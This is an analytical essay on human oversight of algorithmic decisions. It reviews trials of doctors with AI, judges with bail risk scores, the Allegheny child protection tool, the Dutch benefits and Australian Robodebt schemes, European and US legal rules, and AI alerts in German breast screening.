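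A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues tested a standard language model on written cases. Doctors who could use the model showed no statistically significant improvement over doctors with conventional resources, who had a median score of 74%. The model alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors lacked practice in writing prompts.

Some of the same researchers then tried changing how doctors and the model worked together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial with 70 doctors, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

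One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then showed the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its response. Doctors graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
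| Doctors who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

The 75% came from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, so there was no separate control group. Some of their improvement might have come just from looking at the case again. The AI's score was based on only 30 answers and did not differ significantly from either group's. The trial therefore suggests that a better design can bring doctors close to the AI's level, but gives no evidence that doctors and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

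Whether the AI went first made no clear difference overall. Scores were 3 points higher when it did, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 2 points in favour of the doctor going first to 8 in favour of the AI. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. *Who Goes First?* raises the concern that people who see advice early agree with it more often, whether or not it is right. The same effect may explain the higher score here, since agreeing more often raises the score when the advice is usually good and would lower it when the advice is poor.

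In the group that answered before consulting the AI, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted it and fell in 12. A hospital would need to know how serious the errors in those 12 cases were before relying on the average.

In Everett and colleagues' study, the AI's second opinion partly repeated the doctor's own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI sometimes drew on the doctor's answer despite instructions to disregard it. A doctor who becomes more confident because the AI agrees with her may therefore be counting her own opinion twice. Older risk scores don't have this problem, because they don't use the user's opinion as an input.

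Everett and colleagues attribute their better results to the design of the collaboration, since the AI alone scored no higher than in the 2024 trial. They may be right, but the doctors' practice with AI could also explain part of the gain. In the earlier trial, 32% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

Both trials predate the current models; doctors took part in the later one in December 2024 and January 2025. More capable models make it harder for a doctor and a model together to do better than either alone, because the model makes fewer errors for the doctor to catch. Written cases make it harder still, because they give the doctor and the model the same facts. In a real clinic, the doctor takes the history, examines the patient and chooses the tests, so she may have information that the model hasn't been given.

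Even in the written cases, doctors could catch some of the AI's errors. When the AI described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever, one participant pointed out that the case did not mention a fever. The AI then revised its answer to say that the temperature was below the threshold for one.

### Judges who see a risk score

Judges usually have information that the algorithm lacks. They may hear from the defendant or read the police officer's account, while most risk scores in the courts use a few recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a review of the research that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found little sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and studies more often find that judges override them at high rates.

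Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for serious crimes, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but often departed from the recommendations. The researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

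Some of these overrides may not be mistakes. Judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth makes a new offence more likely, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who agrees with both points may understand the score and still depart from it. Other departures are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges' departures from the advice also tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants.

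Bail provides a cleaner test, because judges may by law consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, such as missing court or committing a new crime. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic US city that was one of the first places to give judges a pretrial risk score. Judges often overrode the recommendation, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. The researchers compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same share of defendants. They used the records of other judges who heard similar cases to estimate whether jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

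On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The study covered just 62 judges, so the 10% who did better than the algorithm are only about six people. Results were similar for missed court dates alone.

### Two randomized trials in court

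Other researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge saw the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score discussed earlier. The judge could release the defendant on a signed promise to return or demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

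Randomization solves much of the problem of unseen outcomes. Let r be the share of defendants who would commit an offence if released without cash bail. The judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who offends, and demanding cash from someone who would not have offended. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But it must equal the share of all defendants who would not offend, 1 − r, minus those of them whom the judge released. So

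error rate = (released and offended) + (1 − r) − (released and did not offend).

Because cases were assigned at random to come with or without a recommendation, r is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The same reasoning applies to missed court dates.

The recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, though it had a small effect on the judge's decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties. The effect there was similar, but judges disagreed with the recommendation about twice as often as in the first trial, usually because they were harsher. The table gives percentages of all cases in each group.

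| | Dane County, advice hidden | Dane County, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge more lenient than the advice | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge harsher than the advice | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both Dane County and Utah, showing the recommendation changed the outcome in about 6% of cases. The override rate in cases with advice was about 25% in Dane County and 52% in Utah. But the Utah judges disagreed with the recommendation even more often when they could not see it, so most of the disagreement has nothing to do with how people react to algorithms. Researchers who looked only at cases with advice might have concluded that the Utah judges distrusted the algorithm.

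Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the algorithm's recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to the Dane County judge. For missed court dates, the judge alone was preferable if a needless demand for cash was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who failed to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. They also gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the facts that go into the PSA. Following its advice would also have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions.

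This result appears to contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, but the two studies made different comparisons. The mid-Atlantic study held the release rate fixed, while the Dane County study compared the judge with a recommendation that called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Each area has its own rule for turning the PSA's scores into a recommendation, so some of the judge's advantage may come from a local threshold that was too strict. The county could change that threshold without altering the score.

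The Utah overrides are harder to assess. In the group with visible advice, 11.8% of defendants had a new arrest or citation within two years when the judge followed a recommendation to release them without cash bail, compared with 14.8% when the judge demanded cash despite that recommendation. Perhaps the judges noticed extra risk in the police officer's written account, which the score does not include. They had little other information, because they decided from the file without a hearing. But demanding cash may itself have affected what defendants did. Imai and colleagues stress that cash bail could prevent some defendants from committing a crime and make others more likely to commit one. A score that predicts only what happens without bail cannot be used to tell these two groups apart.

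A judge may also change her decision without having learned anything from the recommendation. Albright found that when bail judges received a lenient recommendation, they made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more often in borderline cases. This may be because the recommendation protects them from blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, recommendations could change many decisions without improving judges' predictions.

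An algorithm's advice may also affect decisions about some people differently from others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, found some signs that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter with men whom the PSA rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

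### When the score itself is wrong

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, described earlier, began showing them a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the system marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

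The county later discovered a fault that had fed incorrect data into some of the scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score that workers saw with the one they should have seen. Their study covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but afterward the cases they chose matched its score more closely. They also often overrode it, declining to investigate 34% of the cases it marked as mandatory and 43% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake.

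Workers were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Later evidence also supported these decisions. After an investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. An offer of services does not prove that the children were in danger, because it is another official's judgement, but it is better evidence than the score alone.

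In this study, though, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. The workers could look up the correct data in the county's records, so the fault left them with information that the displayed score lacked. They might do much worse when the data are correct but the model forecasts badly. The study is strong evidence that people can guard against a technical failure, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a working model.

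De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may not know how to read the records without one. The display also gave no reasons for the score. Showing the data behind it might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

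### Why a few people gain from discretion

The good and bad judges in the mid-Atlantic city used the recorded facts in much the same way, overriding the algorithm about equally often and for defendants whose files looked similar. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have.

Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict each judge's release decisions from the recorded facts. The model reproduces the judge's usual habits but leaves out anything she noticed about a particular person. The good judges did better than the models of their own decisions, so what they noticed was useful. The other judges did worse than their models, so they would have made better decisions by following their usual habits consistently and ignoring everything else.

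The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little about risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

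The problem extends beyond judges. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply. Expertise can justify an exception, but many people who make exceptions lack the relevant expertise.

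Courts can't easily tell in advance which judges' overrides to trust. The better judges had similar backgrounds, politics and years of experience to the others, and differed notably only in being much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could instead keep a record of each judge's overrides, as Meehl proposed for clinicians. But if a judge's overrides are right 55% of the time, the court would need about 400 of them to show with reasonable confidence that she is doing better than a coin toss. At 60%, it would need about 100. The court also can't find out whether a judge was right to jail someone the algorithm recommended releasing.

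That also makes it hard for judges to learn from their own decisions. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges what the best judges pay attention to, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. The idea is based on a survey and on patterns in past decisions, so a court would need to test whether such training improves other judges' overrides.

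## How can human oversight of algorithms be made to work?

Many governments rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, even though people who override an algorithm often make its decisions worse. Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm's output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which usually means the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

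Green argues that people cannot do the checking that these policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes faulty systems look safe enough to use.

### How well do the two claims hold up?

To support the first claim, Green cites police in London who watched the output of a live facial recognition system and believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Explaining an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green also points out that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

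This evidence is a reason to doubt any untested oversight arrangement, but it does not show that people can never oversee algorithms well. Most of it measures how good people's overrides are on average, while an agency may want a reviewer mainly to catch the algorithm's rare failures. The child protection workers in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as an exception, caught many faulty scores because they could look up the correct records. But extra information is not enough, because most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study had it and still did worse than the algorithm. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the reviewer, the system and the kind of error, so an agency has to test its own arrangement.

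Green's main example for the second claim is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, it needs a better safeguard than judges' discretion, which they often use badly.

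Green's examples show officials citing human oversight to defend a system. They do not show that the officials would otherwise have abandoned it, which would require a comparison with agencies that could not use this defence. But the belief that oversight works spreads easily. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, citing only an article in which Green argues nearly the opposite. Elsewhere they acknowledge a "dearth of research" on what oversight should look like in practice.

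### Evidence before use

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", as Green thinks police facial recognition does. If not, it would ask how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, public tests. A reliable algorithm could make most of the decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is unreliable, people alone would make the decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

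The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can oversee the system. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish the results, and an elected body or the public, through a consultation, would decide whether to go ahead. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

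Laboratory results may not last in practice. Judges in Virginia appeared to use their risk scores less over time, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption. Public approval is also a limited safeguard. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Dutch politics was already preoccupied with benefit fraud when the government introduced its risk model in 2013, so a vote might well have approved the model. Publishing the model's inputs might have helped more, because one of them was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

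### What people checked in the Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch benefits office used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 on applications for childcare and rent benefits. Every month, the model gave each draft decision a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error, and staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for. The state secretary for finance told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) that the reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents if something looked wrong.

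A person therefore decided every case. She never saw the model's score, so she could hardly have deferred to it, though she presumably knew that files in her queue counted as risky. Her job was to check the family, and nobody had asked her to check the model. She could not see that it gave people without Dutch nationality a higher score, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. When an applicant did not send the documents, or the office failed to record them properly, the office wrongly cut the benefit. The results of these reviews then became training examples for the model, so it may have learned from the office's mistakes.

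*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports the government's later inquiry into these reviews. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. In a sample of 600 childcare cases, the office wrote to 448 applicants for information, and 221 of them did not reply in full. It sent a reminder to only 71 of the 221 and went straight to a decision on the rest.

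The inquiry found no sign that reviewers treated these applicants more harshly than people the office had selected in other ways. In the comparison group for childcare, reminders were even rarer, at 14 out of 197. The office's own staff did the sampling under the supervision of two outside professors, and they did not judge whether any particular cut was right. If the finding is correct, the harshness came from rules and habits that applied to everyone under review, and the model determined who had to face them. The model also accounts for only part of the affair. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims, while the affair as a whole harmed tens of thousands.

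No human checked one important step. Amnesty International describes how the authorities assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" when a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000. This assumption prevented the parent from repaying in instalments.

The Australian government removed a human check that had been useful. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a fixed rule to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figures. If the two did not match and the person did not supply evidence such as payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year.

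A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software would count that average as her income while she was claiming, and bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

Officers had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records. The automated system could raise a debt without an officer comparing the averaged figure with actual pay. The person who received the letter then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government conceded in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

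An officer who had the woman's payslip could have corrected her bill, which counts against a sweeping version of Green's first claim. But only someone with authority over the whole system, not an individual officer or reviewer, could have changed the averaging rule or removed nationality from the Dutch model.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

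One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it, and engineers had designed the control room without the reading the operators needed.

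Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers. Yet he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he was one of the people who had chosen to use it.

These cases illustrate the pattern but do not show how common it is. Not every reviewer can be excused, since the Detroit detectives could have investigated further. A fair way to judge a reviewer is to ask whether she had the information, time and authority to reach a different decision. A radiologist who must sign 500 screening letters in an hour has about seven seconds for each. If a letter is wrong, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set that workload.

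### Giving the reviewer a task she can do

An agency must first decide what kind of error reviewers should look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) provides a template for this, with an example for software that scores recorded job interviews. In that example, reviewers have to judge whether the score is adequate for each applicant, whether the software works properly for groups of applicants, and whether it discriminates. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time can make only the first judgment. If the software takes two points off everyone with a foreign accent, each score may look reasonable, and reviewers will see the pattern only if they compare groups.

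Many designers recommend that the reviewer record her own view before seeing the algorithm's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, but in the trial with doctors described earlier, the order made no clear difference overall. The recorded first views also show how accurate the reviewer is alone and how often the algorithm changes her mind. She has to review a case in full to form a first view, so an agency that wants to save time could ask for one in a random tenth of cases.

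Reviewers also need enough time. An agency that makes 1,000 decisions a day and has four reviewers, each with seven hours for the task, has about 1.7 minutes of review time per decision. If agreeing takes one minute and overriding takes twenty, because it requires a written reason and a supervisor's signature, a reviewer who overrides more than about one case in 27 will fall behind. The agency would then have made frequent overriding very hard, whatever its official policy. Requiring a short reason for agreeing as well would make the effort of the two choices more equal.

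Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend dedicated staff with the time and power to overturn decisions, but note that agencies often buy these systems to save staff time. Their advice is sensible, but it rests more on experience than on trials. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says researchers have focused on the overseer's attention and on technical features, and have neglected the design of the overseer's job.

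### Measuring what the reviewer catches

An agency can measure a reviewer's performance by secretly adding to her queue cases in which the algorithm's output is known to be wrong. Airports do this with security staff, whose screens occasionally show an image of a weapon that is not in the bag. The agency must stop the reviewer's decisions on these test cases before they reach anyone.

An agency that tests a reviewer with planted errors also needs to know how often she overrides correct decisions, because a reviewer who catches most errors can still make the results worse. Suppose she catches 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, though with so few cases her true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. If the algorithm makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong, catching 70% of the errors removes 140 and leaves 60. If she also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98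 errors, for a total of 158. At 2% she adds 196, and the total rises to 256, more than the 200 errors there would be without a reviewer.

The Allegheny data fault was an accidental test of this kind, and the workers missed more than half of the investigations that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory.

Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. They also make errors more common in the queue, which may make reviewers more alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An agency should therefore plant errors sparingly and collect results over months. One advantage of planted errors is that reviewers who know the next error may be a test have a reason to keep looking.

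### Auditing a random sample

A random audit measures how many errors remain after the reviewer has finished. Someone independent draws decisions at random and investigates each one thoroughly. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n decisions is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after an audit that finds no errors is about 3 divided by the number of decisions checked.

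| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Work at 10 minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a 1% error rate can affect many people. It would mean 930 errors among the 93,000 applications that the Dutch model selected.

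The sample also has to include enough cases from each group the agency is concerned about. If one group makes up 5% of the cases, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 from that group, and finding no errors among those 15 shows only that the group's error rate is below about 18%. To lower that limit to 1%, the agency would need to sample another 285 cases from the group. The auditor can also count only the errors she recognises. If she overlooks three in ten, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

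An auditor can detect frequent errors with a small sample, but needs a much larger one to show that errors are very rare. If one in five of a scheme's debts is wrong, an auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen debts against real payslips has almost a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Australian officials could have done such an audit in a few days.

The Dutch office reviewed some randomly chosen applications and used them as training examples. According to the state secretary's letter, the office evaluated the model's technical performance, the money it brought in and the handling of cases, but thought too little about the model's purpose and its output as a whole.

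### Monitoring, appeal and the power to stop

Some faults show up in totals before anyone knows whether individual decisions were right. In the London screening study, a jump in the recall rate revealed within two weeks that the software's threshold no longer fitted. The Dutch office could have checked who was getting the highest risk scores in its model's first month, since this required no outcome data. When it described the top 1,000 childcare cases for an advisory committee in late 2019, single parents, families with incomes under €20,000 and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. Such an imbalance would have been a reason to investigate, though it does not prove discrimination, since poorer families receive larger benefits and have more at stake.

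Appeals can correct individual errors but are a poor measure of how many there are. People filed 3,700 objections to decisions on the applications that the Dutch model had selected. Even if every objection came from someone whose benefit the office had cut, only 6% or 7% of those people objected. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer, which makes it hard to write an objection.

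Appeals provide little information about the decisions that nobody appeals, as figures from American health insurance show. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve care in advance in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 82% of the refusals appealed. The share of all refusals that were wrong would be about one in ten if every unappealed refusal was right, but about four in five if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. A random audit of unappealed refusals would narrow this range considerably.

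These measurements matter only if someone can act on them. A reviewer can usually stop one decision, but stopping the system is up to a manager, who may have bought it. The Dutch office stopped running its model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It formally abandoned the model eight months later because the model did not meet data protection rules. An agency could instead decide in advance what would trigger a halt, such as two serious errors in an audit of 300, and let someone who is not responsible for the system's savings make the decision. No trial seems to have tested such triggers, but an agency that sets them will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

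### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

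Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR would let an organisation avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". European guidance rules this out by requiring oversight to be more than a "token gesture". Under some guidance, a decision may also count as solely automated if the reviewer almost always agrees with the system. But the agreement rate is a poor test of oversight, because a reviewer should nearly always agree with an excellent algorithm and could reach any override rate by overriding at random.

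SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the bank makes a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In the case before the court, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still covers the score if the person making the final decision merely follows it. The court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply.

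The ruling raises a question about systems like the Dutch one, in which an algorithm only selects files for a person to review. Selection alone could delay a new applicant's first payment by months. The Dutch data protection authority advised the finance ministry on such tools in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its selection tools against Article 22. The tax authority met the deadline of 1 December 2025, according to *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). By then, six years had passed since the benefits office last ran its model, and the plan contained no test results.

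The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR because it allows most solely automated decisions as long as people are told about them and can respond, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, but the Act itself sets no minimum review time or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

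Many public bodies would struggle to show that their reviews are meaningful. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in the summer of 2025, as the Act became law. Interviewees described a lack of standard definitions and measurements, and gaps in human accountability. They also said that council staff were secretly putting case notes into ChatGPT, which councils cannot oversee if they don't know it is happening.

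### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, read its results correctly, guard against automation bias, and have the power to reject a result or shut the system down. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this work to competent, trained people with enough authority. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

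*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. This may be an advantage, since *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who monitors a system effectively and can intervene may protect people better than one who must approve every decision. The Dutch reviewers approved every decision on the files selected for them, and nobody effectively monitored the model.

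The duty to stay alert to automation bias is hard to enforce, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for employers, with questions such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether reviewers' disagreements lead to changes in the system. An employer could answer yes to both without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

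The Act does not say how many errors human overseers should catch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains that such a threshold is difficult to set when there is no agreed standard for "safe enough". Legislators therefore have a reason to hesitate before setting a number, but an employer can still plant test cases and report to the regulator how many the overseers catch.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* expects that until then, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A bank can write a minimum catch rate into its contract with a software supplier, but loan applicants have no say in that contract.

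### American rules for health insurers

Some of the most specific American rules concern insurers that use algorithms to decide whether care is medically necessary. Before a private Medicare plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Federal guidance from 2024 allows software to assist, but the plan must base its decision on the individual patient's circumstances, not only on a prediction drawn from other patients. A California law in force since January 2025 likewise allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make such refusals.

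These rules specify who must review a refusal and what the reviewer must consider, but set no minimum time for the review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. If the figure is right, a doctor's name on a refusal is weak evidence that anyone considered the patient.

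Insurers' computers already record how long a reviewer has a file open, so a regulator could ask for review times at little cost. These would reveal reviews that were too short to be good, such as those lasting one second, but not whether longer reviews were done well. Since 2026, Medicare plans have had to publish how many requests for advance approval they refuse and how many they grant after an appeal. Regulators would learn more about the reviewers by sending independent doctors a random sample of refusals, including ones that no patient appealed.

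## How can AI check doctors' decisions?

In algorithmic oversight, an algorithm monitors human decisions and raises an alert or sends a report. In medicine, a doctor usually decides first, a program then assesses the same case, and the doctor sees an alert only if the two disagree. The program can be useful even if it is no more accurate than she is, provided it catches some of her errors without raising so many false alarms that she stops reading the alerts.

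### A safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software used in the study. In German screening, two radiologists read every scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman.

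Vara's software scores each scan and applies two thresholds. It tags the lowest-scoring scans, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's work list. It shows no tag or alert at first for the highest-scoring 1.5%. If the radiologist then judges one of these scans to be normal, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. She must look again and either change her verdict or reject the alert. The scans between the two thresholds, about four in ten, get neither a tag nor an alert.

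For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the software. Its alerts were a check on the radiologists' decisions, and the radiologists also read the scans it had tagged as normal to check its work.

| | Software checks radiologists | Radiologists check software |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,233 that a radiologist had judged normal | 154,891 that the software had tagged normal |
| Found suspicious on checking | 1,077 | 8,032 |
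| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Scans per cancer | 11 | About 7,700 |
| Needless recalls per cancer | 1.7 | 94 |

A clinic that considered a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall would accept 1.7 needless recalls per cancer, but not 94. The time required also differs greatly. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read a scan with an alert, and even at five minutes each, the alerts would have taken less than an hour per cancer. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal, so having two radiologists read all of these scans would take nearly 170 hours per cancer.

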